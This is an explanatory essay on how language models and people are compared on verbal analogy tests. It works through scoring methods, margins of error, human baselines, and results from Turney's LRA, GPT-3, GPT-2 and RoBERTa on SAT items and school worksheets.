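# Language models and people on analogy tests: what matching scores can and cannot show

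## What an analogy test measures and what "human level" can mean

An analogy compares two pairs of things, or two situations, that share a relation even if the things themselves have little in common. For example, an arm is part of a body as a wheel is part of a car. Psychologists use analogy problems to test reasoning in children and adults, and the SAT, the American college admission test, used to include them. Computer scientists adopted the problems to test their programs, and since 2004 they have repeatedly reported that a program solves them about as well as schoolchildren, college applicants or undergraduates do. What such a result shows depends on what it takes to get an answer right and on where the human score came from.

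The most common analogy problem is the four-term analogy, "A is to B as C is to D", which researchers write A:B::C:D. The solver usually sees A, B and C and has to find D. *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues, 2025) gives this example: a horse belongs to a stable as a chicken belongs to what?

### Egg or chicken coop

A four-year-old may well answer "egg" because eggs and chickens are so strongly linked. The horse and the stable play no part in that answer. Choosing an answer for its strong link to C, whatever the relation between A and B, is called association. An older child or an adult will more likely answer "chicken coop" by relational mapping, which means working out how the stable relates to the horse (people keep horses in stables) and looking for something that relates to a chicken in the same way.

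Psychologists generally assume that people solve an analogy in four steps, which Johnson and colleagues set out. The solver first encodes the terms, recalling what matters about horses, stables and chickens. The solver then looks for a relation between A and B. There is always more than one. A stable houses a horse, but it is also bigger than a horse and stands on the same farm. Next, the solver matches the horse with the chicken and applies the likeliest relation to the chicken, which gives the coop. Finally, the solver checks that the answer relates to the chicken as the stable does to the horse, which a coop does and an egg does not.

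Researchers agree less on the order of the steps than on the steps themselves. Some cognitive models run them in sequence and others in parallel. In their review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) count five processes and stress that they can happen at the same time. One of the five, rerepresentation, means redescribing a pair until the match improves. For example, a solver who starts from "is a building for" may have to loosen it to "is a shelter for" so that it fits a small wire coop.

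Mapping the relation and simply following an association with the third term, C, often lead to the same answer, which is a problem for test designers. In table:legs::tree:? the right answer is "roots", but "roots" might come to mind from "tree" alone. A right answer is good evidence of mapping only if some wrong answer is at least as strongly associated with C. Researchers call the wrong options distractors, and the ones related to C cause the most errors. Kucwaj, Ociepka and Chuderski (2022) gave people four-term problems with several kinds of distractor in *Various sources of distraction during analogical reasoning*. Distractors linked in meaning to C accounted for half of all errors, followed by those in the same category as C, at 19 per cent.

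### What children look at

Johnson and colleagues describe a gradual shift from association to relations between roughly four and eight years old. Some of the best evidence comes from watching where children look. Thibaut and French (2016), in *Analogical reasoning, control and executive functions*, tested 117 people: five-year-olds, eight-year-olds, 13-year-olds and adults. The problems used drawings instead of words. Each screen showed A, B and C above four possible answers, and participants had to point to the one that went with C in the same way as B went with A. In half the trials, one wrong answer was a distractor related to C.

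The five- and eight-year-olds both chose correctly about 92 per cent of the time without that distractor and 58 per cent with it. The 13-year-olds dropped from 100 per cent to the mid-80s, and the adults hardly dropped. Eye tracking also showed that in the first third of a trial, the five- and eight-year-olds spent the largest share of their time looking at C, while the older groups spent it on A and B. This analysis covered only trials that ended in a correct answer, so even the children who got a problem right had tended to start from C.

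At every age, the most common early eye movement was between A and B, but younger children also made more of the other movements. The study cannot show at what age the adult habit begins, because nobody between eight and 13 took part. It also provides less information about adults. According to *Eye Movements Reveal Optimal Strategies for Analogical Reasoning*, the small number of trials and near-perfect scores make it hard to tell how distractors affect an adult's strategy.

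The score of 58 per cent may also reflect guessing, since a child who ignored A and B, picked out the two drawings that go with C, and chose between them at random would score 50 per cent on average. Thibaut and French rejected this explanation because the higher-scoring children also began with C, and because eye movements on correct trials differed from those on errors from the start, which random choice would not produce. Their conclusion seems right for the groups as a whole, though some children may still have guessed some of the time.

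One explanation for why young children lean on C is that they lack knowledge. A child who does not know that rudders steer ships cannot solve bicycle:handlebars::ship:?, however well the child reasons. The other explanation is limited executive function, the ability to hold several things in mind and suppress a tempting response. Lack of knowledge cannot explain much of the result above, because Thibaut and French checked afterwards that the children understood the relations and threw out the trials where they did not. In *Children's Failure in Analogical Reasoning Tasks*, Glady, French and Thibaut (2017) tested 126 children aged four to six. Forty got the standard task, and the researchers steered the other 86 towards the A:B pair by showing it before the rest, having the child say aloud how A and B went together, or both. Steering improved performance, but it made performance worse in a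 second experiment, where the most obvious relation between A and B (they had the same colour) was misleading. Attention to A and B therefore seems to shape the answer.

Because of this history, "association" has connotations of child development in research on machines. Johnson and colleagues, for instance, asked whether eight language models solve analogies the way young children do, and compared the models' scores with those of Dutch schoolchildren.

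### The formats

Unlike the chicken problem, an SAT analogy item gives the solver one pair of words and asks for a second pair that matches it. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues, 2021) includes an item in which the given pair is word:language and the options are paint:portrait, poetry:rhythm, note:music, tale:story and week:year. The answer is note:music. The item is harder than it looks because a year consists of weeks, much as a language consists of words, so the solver has to see that note:music is the closer match.

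In other tests, the solver chooses only D from a list, or must produce D without one. The children in *To What Extent Is General Intelligence Relevant to Causal Reasoning?* had to finish "The sky is to blue as snow is to …". Producing an answer rules out lucky guesses among options, but it makes marking harder because, as Petersen and colleagues note, many words can be correct, and in varying degrees. For the chicken, "henhouse" would surely be acceptable, and "barn" might be.

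Letter-string analogies use strings of letters instead of meaningful words. If abc changes to abd, what does lmn change to? Most people move the last letter on by one and answer lmo. But lmd is also defensible, on the rule "replace the last letter with d", so a marker who accepts only lmo is favoring one rule over another that also fits.

Matrix problems, such as the well-known Raven's Progressive Matrices, put a pattern in a grid. Raven's uses shapes. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a version out of digits so that a text-only model could take it. In one problem, the top row is 5 9 3, 8 9 2, 1 9 7. The middle row is 8 4 7, 1 4 3, 5 4 2. The bottom row is 1 2 2, 5 2 7, and a blank. The left-hand digits in every row are 5, 8 and 1 in some order, so the blank starts with 8. The middle digit stays the same along a row, so the next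 digit is 2. The right-hand digits are also 3, 2 and 7 in some order in every row, so the last digit is 3 and the answer is 8 2 3.

Story analogies are the longest format. Webb and colleagues showed participants a source story and two others with similar events. The correct choice was the one that also matched the source in why those events happened.

A test's format sets the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. It is 20 per cent with five options, 50 per cent with two stories, and close to zero when the solver must produce a string of letters or digits. A solver can beat chance without knowing the relation. One who can rule out two wrong options out of five and guesses among the rest will average 33 per cent. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that models can often answer items from popular multiple-choice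 tests without seeing the question.

### Giving the test to a language model

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Next-word models such as GPT-2 predict each token from the ones before it, while masked models such as RoBERTa predict a hidden token from the text on both sides. Neither type was built to take tests, and researchers have two ways of getting answers from them.

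One way to get an answer from a model is to compare probabilities. Ushio and colleagues turned each option into a sentence, such as "word is to language as note is to music", and computed its perplexity, a number that falls as the probability the model gives the sentence rises. In the simplest version of their method, the option with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's answer. For a next-word model, they calculated perplexity from left to right through the sentence. For RoBERTa, they hid each token in turn, took the probability the model gave the correct one, and combined the results into what they call pseudo-perplexity.

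Other researchers score only the answer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the usual procedure: given the question x, compute the logarithm of the probability of each answer string, and take the highest. For an answer y made of several tokens this is a sum,

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

and the sum has a side effect, since every extra token makes it lower. Take some made-up numbers for the chicken. Suppose a model gives "egg" a probability of 0.10, and "chicken coop" 0.20 for the first word and 0.40 for the second, so 0.08 for the two together. The logarithms are −2.30 and −2.53, and the model has answered "egg". Now divide by the number of tokens, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) does to offset this bias. "Egg" stays at −2.30, "chicken coop" rises to −1.26, and the same model with the same probabilities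 has answered "chicken coop".

The other way is to give the model the question and read the answer it writes. Many commercial models can only be tested this way, because their makers do not give access to the probabilities. Johnson and colleagues had to use both methods. They scored their two masked models by the probability of each option, and gave the others the problem with its five options and asked them to pick one.

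The scoring method can change a model's score substantially. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models on the digit matrices with both methods. Models did better when the researchers compared the probabilities of the listed answers than when the models had to produce the digits themselves, and the gap tended to be widest for the smallest models. *Look at the Text* (2024) found the opposite on a general-knowledge test with chat-trained models. One version of Google's Gemma scored 30.2 per cent by the probability of its first token and 50.8 per cent by its written answer, while a Mistral model scored about 53 per cent by either method. These models are small by present standards, but no general correction converts one kind of score into the other, and a person taking the same test is scored only on the answers they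 produce.

### How far a score can wobble

Suppose a solver gets 60 items right out of 100. A different 100 items of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a very large pool, which leads to the standard formula. For an accuracy p on n items, the 95 per cent margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

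With p = 0.6 and n = 100, the square root is 0.049 and the margin is 0.096, so the interval runs from about 50 to 70 per cent. Human averages of 52 and 68 per cent both lie inside it. A result of "no different from people" is therefore rather easy to get on a short test. Using four times as many items would halve the margin.

The formula gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time on 100-item tests. At a perfect score, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the test left no uncertainty. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 84 to 100 per cent for a score of 20 out of 20.

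A human average depends on which people took the test, as well as on which items were chosen. Webb and colleagues' charts show a 95 per cent interval across problems for the model, GPT-3, but a single standard error across participants for the students. These bars measure different things, so they are hard to compare by eye. When the model and the people answered the same items, it is better to compare their results item by item. Miller shows that, for two models, this reduces the margin of error whenever they tend to miss the same questions. The same arithmetic should apply to a model and an average person, if the study recorded people's results on each item.

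### Three kinds of human figure

Often no people took the test. The weakest human figure is a grade label, which is the school grade or difficulty level that a publisher assigns to an item. Ushio and colleagues took two sets of problems from an educational website, one for American pupils in grades 4 to 12 and one with five levels from "high-beginning" to "high-advanced", the fourth supposedly equal to the SAT. These labels tell us who the problems were meant for, but not how well those people do on them. A model that gets 60 per cent of the grade 4 items right has not necessarily matched fourth-graders, because they might get 40 per cent or 90.

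An estimated average is better because it at least concerns real test-takers. For the SAT problems, Webb and colleagues used an estimate of how well high school students taking the SAT would do on average. Such an estimate is only as good as its assumptions, and it comes without scores for single items, so nobody can check whether the model and the students did poorly on the same problems.

The third kind is a score measured on the same items. For the digit matrices, Webb and colleagues tested 40 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. This is by far the most useful figure, but it describes only those 40 students, and the average doesn't show how much their scores varied. GPT-3 scored above the student average, but the best student got every problem right.

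People and models may be tested under different conditions even when the items are the same. Thibaut and French gave their participants two practice trials with feedback. Models often get only the question, which researchers call zero-shot testing; few-shot testing adds a few solved examples. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe a grammar comparison in which people had beaten language models on deeply nested sentences. Only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

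Published reports seldom give enough detail to check for this. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 reports on tests for models that handle images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and just one of those mentioned a time limit for the people taking the test. Analogy research may be more careful, because psychologists do much of it.

### Performance and competence

A model's training data may also contain the test items or close copies of them. This is called contamination, and it is a worry with any test that has been on the internet for years. Webb and colleagues wrote the digit matrices partly to avoid it.

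Contamination is one reason a test score may not reflect ability. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, while one who knows the material may still perform badly because of panic. Language models can also perform worse than their competence allows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot reply in the format a test requires but may show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

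## SAT analogies and the 57 per cent college applicant

*Learning Analogies and Semantic Relations* (Turney and Littman, 2003) estimates from published exam statistics that the average American college applicant gets 57 per cent of SAT analogy items right. Peter Turney, a researcher at the National Research Council Canada, compared a program with this figure in 2004, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-3 in 2020. No group of applicants ever took the set of items that the programs took.

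### The 374 items

Turney, Michael Littman and two colleagues compiled the set in 2003 from material for students preparing for the SAT. They scanned 190 items from a book of real SAT exams, typed 80 from guidebooks, and took 90 from unofficial preparation websites and 14 from the website of the Educational Testing Service. So at least half of the items are real exam questions, and many of the rest are imitations of varying quality.

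In one item, the given pair is mason:stone and the options are teacher:chalk, carpenter:wood, soldier:gun, photograph:camera and book:word. The answer is carpenter:wood, and a solver could find it just by noticing that masons and carpenters are similar. That doesn't work for traffic:street, where the answer is water:riverbed, because traffic is not much like water and another option, car:garage, looks much closer.

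Turney later tested such shortcuts on the whole set in *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (2006). Choosing the option whose words most resemble the given words scored 35 per cent at best, where guessing would score 20. Choosing the option whose two words most often occur together scored only 11.8 per cent. The test writers seem to have expected that strategy and chosen the wrong options to defeat it.

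### Where the 57 per cent comes from

The verbal part of the SAT had 78 items, only some of them analogies. Students gained a point for each right answer, lost a quarter of a point for each wrong one, and got nothing for each one they skipped. The College Board, which runs the SAT, converted this raw score to a scale from 200 to 800. In 2002, college-bound high school seniors averaged 504 on that scale, which Turney and Littman matched to a raw score of 36.

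To turn 36 points into a share of right answers, they assumed that the student answered everything. If c answers are right, the other 78 − c are wrong, so

c − (78 − c)/4 = 36

which gives c = 44.4, and 44.4 out of 78 is 57 per cent.

Real students skip some items, but this has little effect on the 57 per cent estimate. A student with 42 right, 24 wrong and 12 skipped again has a raw score of 36, though only 54 per cent of the answers are right. Blind guessing on the 12 skipped items would add about 2.4 right answers, bringing the total to 44.4 again. The 57 per cent therefore describes a student who guesses instead of skipping, which makes it a fair comparison for a program that answers every item. It would be a little low if students could have ruled out some of the options on the items they skipped.

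The last step is less certain because Turney and Littman assumed that their 374 analogies were as hard as the verbal section as a whole. They noted that, according to the book of real exams, analogies may be slightly harder than other verbal items, in which case the average student would get fewer than 57 per cent of them right.

Turney later added a second caveat. The 2004 program scored 61.1 per cent on the 190 items from real exams and 51.1 per cent on the other 184, so the unofficial items may be harder than real ones. Like the first caveat, this would mean that 57 per cent is too high for people and that the comparison is unfair to the programs. The evidence for the second caveat is weak, though, because with so few items in each half, the margin of error on a ten-point gap is about ten points, and items that are hard for a program are not necessarily hard for a student.

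Students' scores also varied widely around the average. In Turney and Littman's conversion table, a student at about the 27th percentile got 46 per cent right and one at about the 74th got 71 per cent, so roughly half of all applicants fell within that 25-point range. A program could therefore score well below 57 per cent and still do better than many applicants.

### Solving analogies by counting phrases

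Turney's program uses the phrases that join two words as evidence of how the words are related. Turney and Littman first tried this with a fixed list of 64 joining terms, such as "of", "in the" and "with". They put each term between the two words in both orders, making 128 phrases, and looked up how many web pages AltaVista, a search engine of the time, found for each phrase. For example, "traffic in the street" had 544 hits and "street on traffic" had seven, while "water in the riverbed" had 77 and "riverbed on water" had none.

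Each word pair thus became a list of 128 numbers (the logarithms of the counts, after adding one to each). The program compared two lists, r and s, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(r, s) = (r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + …) / (√(r₁² + r₂² + …) × √(s₁² + s₂² + …))

The cosine is 1 when the lists are proportional to each other and 0 when the pairs have no phrases in common. The program chose the option with the highest cosine. For traffic:street, it chose water:riverbed (0.693) over car:garage (0.688). It got 176 of the 374 items right, or 47 per cent.

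*Human-Level Performance on Word Analogy Questions by Latent Relational Analysis* (Turney, 2004) describes a better version of an earlier method, called Latent Relational Analysis (LRA). For example, the program might compare the given pair quart:volume with the option mile:distance.

1. The program looks up words similar to "quart" and "volume" in an automatically built thesaurus. It keeps the three variant pairs that occur together most often in a collection of about 50 billion words. Here these are liter:volume, gallon:volume and, less sensibly, pumping:volume.
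2. For every pair, it finds all phrases of up to five words that begin with one word and end with the other, such as "volume of milk in quarts". It turns the words in between into patterns by replacing some, all or none of them with blanks, and keeps the 4,000 patterns that the most pairs share.
3. It builds a table with a row for each pair and a column for each pattern in each order. For the SAT items, the table had 17,232 rows and 8,000 columns. A cell records how often that pair occurs in that pattern, with more weight on patterns that distinguish between pairs.
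4. It compresses the 8,000 columns to 300 with singular value decomposition, a standard method for approximating a large table by a smaller one with as little error as possible. This reduces noise and helps with pairs for which the collection has few phrases.
5. It compares the four versions of quart:volume with the four versions of mile:distance, which makes 16 cosines, and averages those at least as high as the cosine of the original two pairs.

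The original cosine was 0.525 and the average was 0.677. The runner-up, friction:heat, averaged 0.428, so the program answered correctly. The variant with "pumping" did not affect the average, because all its cosines were below 0.525 and were excluded.

LRA took almost nine days to process the set. It got 210 items right and 160 wrong, and skipped four. One of the skipped items began with heckler:disconcert, and neither those two words nor any of their variants occurred close together in the collection. The score was 56.1 per cent, or 56.4 per cent if each skipped item counts as a fifth of a point, the average from guessing.

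### What "human-level" meant in 2004

Turney called this human-level performance because the 95 per cent interval around LRA's score, from about 51 to 61 per cent, includes 57. The formula from the previous section gives the same interval, since with 374 items the margin is about five points.

This standard is easy to meet. Without the compression step, LRA got 198 items right, or 52.9 per cent, and the interval around that score also includes 57. Turney also ran LRA on a subset of 100 items, where it scored 51 per cent. With so few items, the interval ran from 41 to 61, so that score counted as human-level too.

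The test also treats 57 per cent as exact. Sampling error in the exam average is probably tiny, but the assumptions behind the estimate could be wrong by an unknown amount, perhaps several points. LRA did better than applicants if they would average less than 51 per cent on these items, and worse if they would average more than 61. The result is compatible with LRA matching the average applicant, but doesn't establish that it did.

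### GPT-3

OpenAI gave GPT-3 the same items in 2020. The model got 53.7 per cent right zero-shot, 59.1 per cent with one solved example in the prompt, and 65.2 per cent few-shot. The table shows these scores beside the earlier ones, with intervals calculated with the same formula.

| Method | Year | Correct (%) | 95 per cent interval | Compared with 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best word-similarity method | 2006 | 35.0 | 30–40 | below |
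| Phrase counts, 64 joining terms | 2003 | 47.1 | 42–52 | below |
| LRA without compression | 2004 | 52.9 | 48–58 | no clear difference |
| LRA | 2004 | 56.1 | 51–61 | no clear difference |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 2020 | 53.7 | 49–59 | no clear difference |
| GPT-3, one example | 2020 | 59.1 | 54–64 | no clear difference |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 2020 | 65.2 | 60–70 | above |

Of the three GPT-3 scores, only the few-shot one differs from 57 per cent by more than its margin of error. GPT-3 scored below applicants without examples and above them with one, but both differences are within the margin, so neither shows a real gap. The few-shot lead is fairly solid, and accounting for Turney's two caveats would only widen it. On Turney and Littman's conversion table, 66 per cent correct puts a student at about the 66th percentile, which is good but not exceptional.

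Still, the prompt moved GPT-3's score by 11.5 points, more than the eight points between its best score and the applicants' supposed average. The few-shot prompt probably makes for the fairest comparison, because few students can have taken the SAT without having seen an analogy item, and this set comes from practice books and websites.

Those same books and websites raise the problem of contamination. OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on text from the web and tried to remove test items from the training text, but a bug left some in. The company then looked for overlaps between each test and the training text, and compared the model's score on the whole test with its score on the items without overlaps. It picked out six groups of tests for a closer look, and the SAT analogies were not among them, which is somewhat reassuring. But OpenAI searched for matching runs of words, usually 13, so it could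 have missed an item that a preparation site printed in a different layout, for instance with colons in place of "is to".

The few-shot score is six years old and still the highest in the table. Ushio and colleagues ran GPT-2 and RoBERTa on SAT items in 2021, mainly to compare ways of getting answers out of a model. *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* (2023) took one valid and one invalid analogy from each SAT item, which gave 748 problems, and the solver has to judge whether each analogy is valid. Guessing scores 50 per cent on that task, compared with 20 per cent on the original items, so the results don't belong in the same table.

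Current models are so much stronger than GPT-3 that they would very likely score well above 65 per cent. Such a score would be hard to interpret, however, because researchers have shared these items since 2003. New items are also scarce, since the College Board dropped analogies from the SAT in 2005.

### Does the phrase counter spoil the comparison?

LRA is a program that counts phrases, compresses a table and computes cosines. If it can score about as well as the average applicant is thought to, then a score of 57 per cent does not seem enough on its own to show that a solver reasons as applicants do.

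A defender of the test could reply that LRA does something like analogical reasoning, since it describes how A relates to B and how C relates to D, then checks whether the descriptions match. This is partly right, because the shortcuts that ignore relations got 35 per cent at best. A score in the high fifties therefore shows that a program has information about relations between words, not just about which words are similar or occur together.

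But LRA spreads this information across many patterns. A student can state the relation directly, by saying that a street carries traffic as a riverbed carries water, but Turney found no single pattern in LRA that did the same. When he kept only the largest entry in each pair's list of patterns, the score fell to 30.5 per cent, and he had to keep about 300 entries per pair before the program was no longer reliably worse than the full version.

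LRA's abilities are also much narrower than a student's. When two words never occur near each other in its text, it has to use similar words instead, and if those never occur together either, as with "heckler" and "disconcert", it cannot answer. A student who knows both words can still work out how they relate. Even with familiar words, having only five options helps the program a lot. When Turney and Littman gave their earlier program 369 options per item instead of five, it ranked the official answer first only 8.4 per cent of the time. That figure somewhat understates the program's ability, since some of its other choices were good. For barley:grain it preferred aluminum:metal to the official pine:tree, arguably correctly. But the result suggests that picking the best of five pairs is much easier than coming up with an analogy.

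So the argument succeeds against anyone who infers human-like reasoning from a score of about 57 per cent, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 works the way LRA does. We can infer little about a method from its score, so the score doesn't justify dismissing GPT-3 as a phrase counter either.

GPT-3's best score is also nine points above LRA's, which is more than the margin of error of about seven points on the difference. Phrase counting might close some of that gap with more text. When Turney ran the older method on a collection about a tenth the size, its score fell from 47.1 to 38.5 per cent, largely because it had to skip more items. Turney expected that LRA would also do better with a larger collection. The nine-point gap is some evidence that GPT-3 has an advantage over LRA, but we can't tell from it whether that advantage is better reasoning or just more text.

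The applicants' scores are also hard to interpret, because SAT analogies test vocabulary as well as reasoning. One item gives audacious:boldness, and the answer is sanctimonious:hypocrisy. A 17-year-old who doesn't know the word "sanctimonious" may well get this wrong, however good they are at analogies. The word presumably appears many times in GPT-3's training data. Applicants could therefore miss items because they don't know the words, while a model with a similar score misses items because it mishandles the relations. Checking this would require applicants' results on individual items.

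## School analogies graded by level: GPT-2 and RoBERTa

Researchers could estimate a human average for the SAT items (57 per cent) from exam statistics, but school worksheets have no such statistics, only a label for grade or level. In 2021, Ushio and colleagues at Cardiff University gave worksheet items to three language models. The best, RoBERTa, got about 58 per cent right. A later paper cited the study as an example of models solving analogies about as well as people do, although Ushio and colleagues tested no people.

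### The worksheets

The items come from English for Everyone, a website that offers printable exercises for teachers. Its *Analogies Worksheets* page lists a Unit 2, with three sheets for each American school grade from 1 to 12, and a Unit 4, with ten sheets at each of five levels. The fourth level is labeled "SAT" and the fifth "GRE", after the exam for admission to American graduate schools. Ushio and colleagues used 252 items from the Unit 2 sheets for grades 4 to 12, and 480 from Unit 4. They have the same form as SAT analogies, but with three to five options.

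The Unit 2 and Unit 4 sets overlap. When *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* pooled them in 2023 and removed the repeats, 604 of the 732 items were left. As many as half of the Unit 2 items may therefore also be in Unit 4, so similar scores on both are weaker confirmation than similar scores on two sets with no shared items.

The labels are also only a rough guide to who does the exercises. Read Theory, a sister site, supplied Unit 2. Lesson Planet's *Analogies 2 (Level 8)* (2012), a catalogue entry for a Read Theory sheet, lists the sheet for grades 7 to 9. That sheet gives pupils partly written sentences to help them work out how the words are related. Another Read Theory sheet gives less help as the pupil goes on, according to Lesson Planet. So even if a teacher had kept the marks, some would be for work done with help that the models did not get.

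Boteanu and Chernova (2015), who first used Unit 2, report results by grade, but for a program rather than pupils. In *Solving and Explaining Analogy Questions Using Semantic Networks*, they took 227 items for grades 1 to 12 and solved them with ConceptNet, a large network of words joined by relations such as "is a" and "part of". For goose:flock, the network contains the chain "a goose is a bird, and a bird is part of a flock". The program looked for chains like this and chose the option whose chain best matched that of the given pair. It got up to 85 per cent right for grades 1 to 4, and did worse on harder items. These percentages exclude the items it skipped because it found no match. The only people in the study were online workers who judged whether the program's explanations made sense.

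### How a sentence gets a score

In its simplest version, Ushio and colleagues' method picks the option whose "A is to B as C is to D" sentence has the lowest perplexity. For a sentence x made of m tokens, they define this as

f(x) = exp(−[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₘ | x₁ … xₘ₋₁)])

If a model gives the three tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the perplexity without adjusting for length is 1/0.01, or 100. The usual definition divides the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens to offset the bias against longer sentences, which would make the perplexity about 4.6.

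A sentence may have low perplexity because its words are common or suit the topic, even if the analogy is poor. Ushio and colleagues therefore also tried a version of the score that corrects for how likely the words are regardless of the analogy.

One of the grade 4 items gives poor:money. The right answer is tired:energy, because poor people lack money and tired people lack energy. One of the wrong answers is hungry:water. Suppose these were the only two options, and that a model produced the following (made-up) perplexities for "poor is to money as … is to …", including the two combinations that are not options:

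| | energy | water |
|---|---|---|
| tired | 50 | 60 |
| hungry | 100 | 45 |

Plain perplexity picks hungry:water, because 45 is lower than 50. But "water" has fairly low perplexity with either word before it, 105 in total against 150 for "energy", so it may be winning just because it is a likely word. The correction turns the perplexities into shares and computes

score = −log(share of the pair) + α × log(share of the last word)

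where the highest score wins and α sets the strength of the correction. The pair tired:energy has a share of 50/95 and "energy" has a share of 150/255. With α at 0.4, tired:energy scores 0.43 and hungry:water 0.39, so the right answer wins. With α at 0.2, the scores are 0.54 and 0.57, and the wrong answer wins.

The full formula has a second correction, with its own weight, for the third word of the analogy. As published, the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, so the version above moves the minus sign outside the logarithm. The method can also use word order. An analogy remains valid in eight of the 24 orders of its four words, for instance "tired is to energy as poor is to money". Ushio and colleagues could combine the scores for these eight and subtract a weighted score for the other 16.

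### Choosing the settings

This method requires a researcher to choose the weights, the way of combining the orders, and one of six sentence templates. Ushio and colleagues considered more than 150,000 combinations. For each model and each test, they took the combination that did best on about a tenth of the items (24 for Unit 2 and 48 for Unit 4), then measured accuracy on the remaining 228 and 432.

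Because they kept these items separate, the search did not inflate the reported scores. But 24 items allow only 25 different scores, so with so many settings to choose from, a large number of combinations must have tied or nearly tied, and the winner may have won by luck. Tuning on so few items can also lower accuracy. With another scoring rule in the study, based on pointwise mutual information, tuning lowered GPT-2's accuracy on Unit 2 from 44.7 to 37.7 per cent, and RoBERTa's on Unit 4 from 44.0 to 38.7.

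The best settings also differed from test to test. RoBERTa did best on the Unit 2 tuning items with the template "what A is to B, C is to D", and on the Unit 4 tuning items with a wordier one that starts "As I explained earlier".

### The results

The table gives the percentage of items each method got right. "Tuned" means the corrected perplexity with the chosen settings, and "untuned" means plain perplexity with the simplest template.

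| Method | Unit 2 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, tuned | 58.3 | 57.4 |
| RoBERTa, untuned | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| GPT-2, tuned | 50.9 | 49.5 |
| GPT-2, untuned | 41.2 | 44.9 |
| BERT, tuned | 44.7 | 41.2 |
| BERT, untuned | 32.9 | 34.0 |
| GloVe | 46.5 | 39.8 |
| FastText | 43.0 | 40.7 |
| Words that occur together | 32.9 | 39.1 |
| Chance | 23.6 | 24.2 |

BERT is an earlier masked model from Google. GloVe and FastText are older still. They are word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers, and are not language models in the sense used so far. To solve an analogy with them, Ushio and colleagues subtracted one word's numbers from the other's in each pair, then chose the option whose difference was closest in direction to that of the given pair.

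With its scoring rule tuned, RoBERTa beat FastText by more than 15 points on both units. The margins of error are about six points on Unit 2 and five on Unit 4, so the improvement is real. The evidence that GPT-2 improves on FastText is weaker, since without tuning it did slightly worse on Unit 2. Tuning added eight or nine points to RoBERTa's score, roughly the size of its lead over tuned GPT-2. RoBERTa's 58 per cent therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the model, and a different reasonable rule would have given 49.

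The method in the row "Words that occur together" ignores the given pair. It picks the option whose two words appear near each other in Wikipedia more often than their separate frequencies would predict. It scored 39.1 per cent on Unit 4, almost as much as FastText, but only 23.3 per cent on the SAT items, where guessing gets 20. The worksheet writers seem to have chosen wrong answers less carefully than the SAT's writers did. Some of their wrong pairs are presumably so loosely connected that a solver can rule them out without looking at the given pair.

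Ushio and colleagues also ran the models on the SAT items. GPT-2 got 57.8 per cent of the full set right, just above both Turney's LRA and the 57 per cent estimated for college applicants. But its settings were chosen using the same items it was scored on, and the researchers present this score only as an upper bound. A fairer figure is 56.7 per cent, which GPT-2 got on 337 items with settings chosen on the other 37. The margin of error is about five points, so this score can't be distinguished from the applicants' 57. However, the settings were chosen by trying thousands of ways of phrasing the items, which nobody does for a student. With the plain template, GPT-2 got 41.4 per cent of the full set.

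### What the levels show

Accuracy generally fell as the grade or level rose. Ushio and colleagues conclude that items that are harder for humans are also harder for the models. They may well be right, but their only evidence about humans is the publisher's labels. The hardest levels contain more abstract relations, as in witness:testimony::generator:electricity, and rarer words, as in grouch:cantankerous::palace:ornate, both of which pupils would probably find hard too.

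A drop in accuracy at higher grades is not a sign that a model reasons like a pupil. The ConceptNet program, which traced links in a network, also became less accurate as the grades rose. Rare words are hard for almost any solver because there is less to learn from.

Some of the decline could come from the number of answer options. Guessing gets 33 per cent with three options and 20 per cent with five. If the easier sheets tended to have fewer options, a solver that guessed every answer would also score lower at the higher levels. Ushio and colleagues acknowledge that the levels are not fully comparable because the number of options varies.

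The results for single grades are also very imprecise. Unit 2 has 228 test items spread over nine grades, or about 25 per grade, so each grade's score has a margin of error of about 19 points. A score of 60 per cent on one grade's items would be compatible with a true accuracy from 41 to 79 per cent, and two grades would have to differ by about 27 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Unit 4 gives more precise results, with about 86 items per level and a margin of about ten points. Data like these can show an overall downward trend, but they could not place RoBERTa at the level of a particular grade, even if somebody had tested the pupils.

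### Six mistakes on grade 4 items

Ushio and colleagues list all six grade 4 items that tuned RoBERTa got wrong. If that grade has about 25 test items, the model got roughly three-quarters of them right.

Three of the mistakes are clear-cut. For hilarious:funny, RoBERTa chose right:wrong, which are opposites. For wrench:tool, it chose tree:forest over carrot:vegetable, although a tree is part of a forest, not a kind of forest. For poor:money, it chose hungry:water, as in the example above.

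Ushio and colleagues find the other three answers reasonable. RoBERTa matched beautiful:pretty with brave:valiant (the official answer was terrible:bad), shield:protect with song:sing (officially vehicle:transport), and sick:health with sad:emotion (officially scared:courage).

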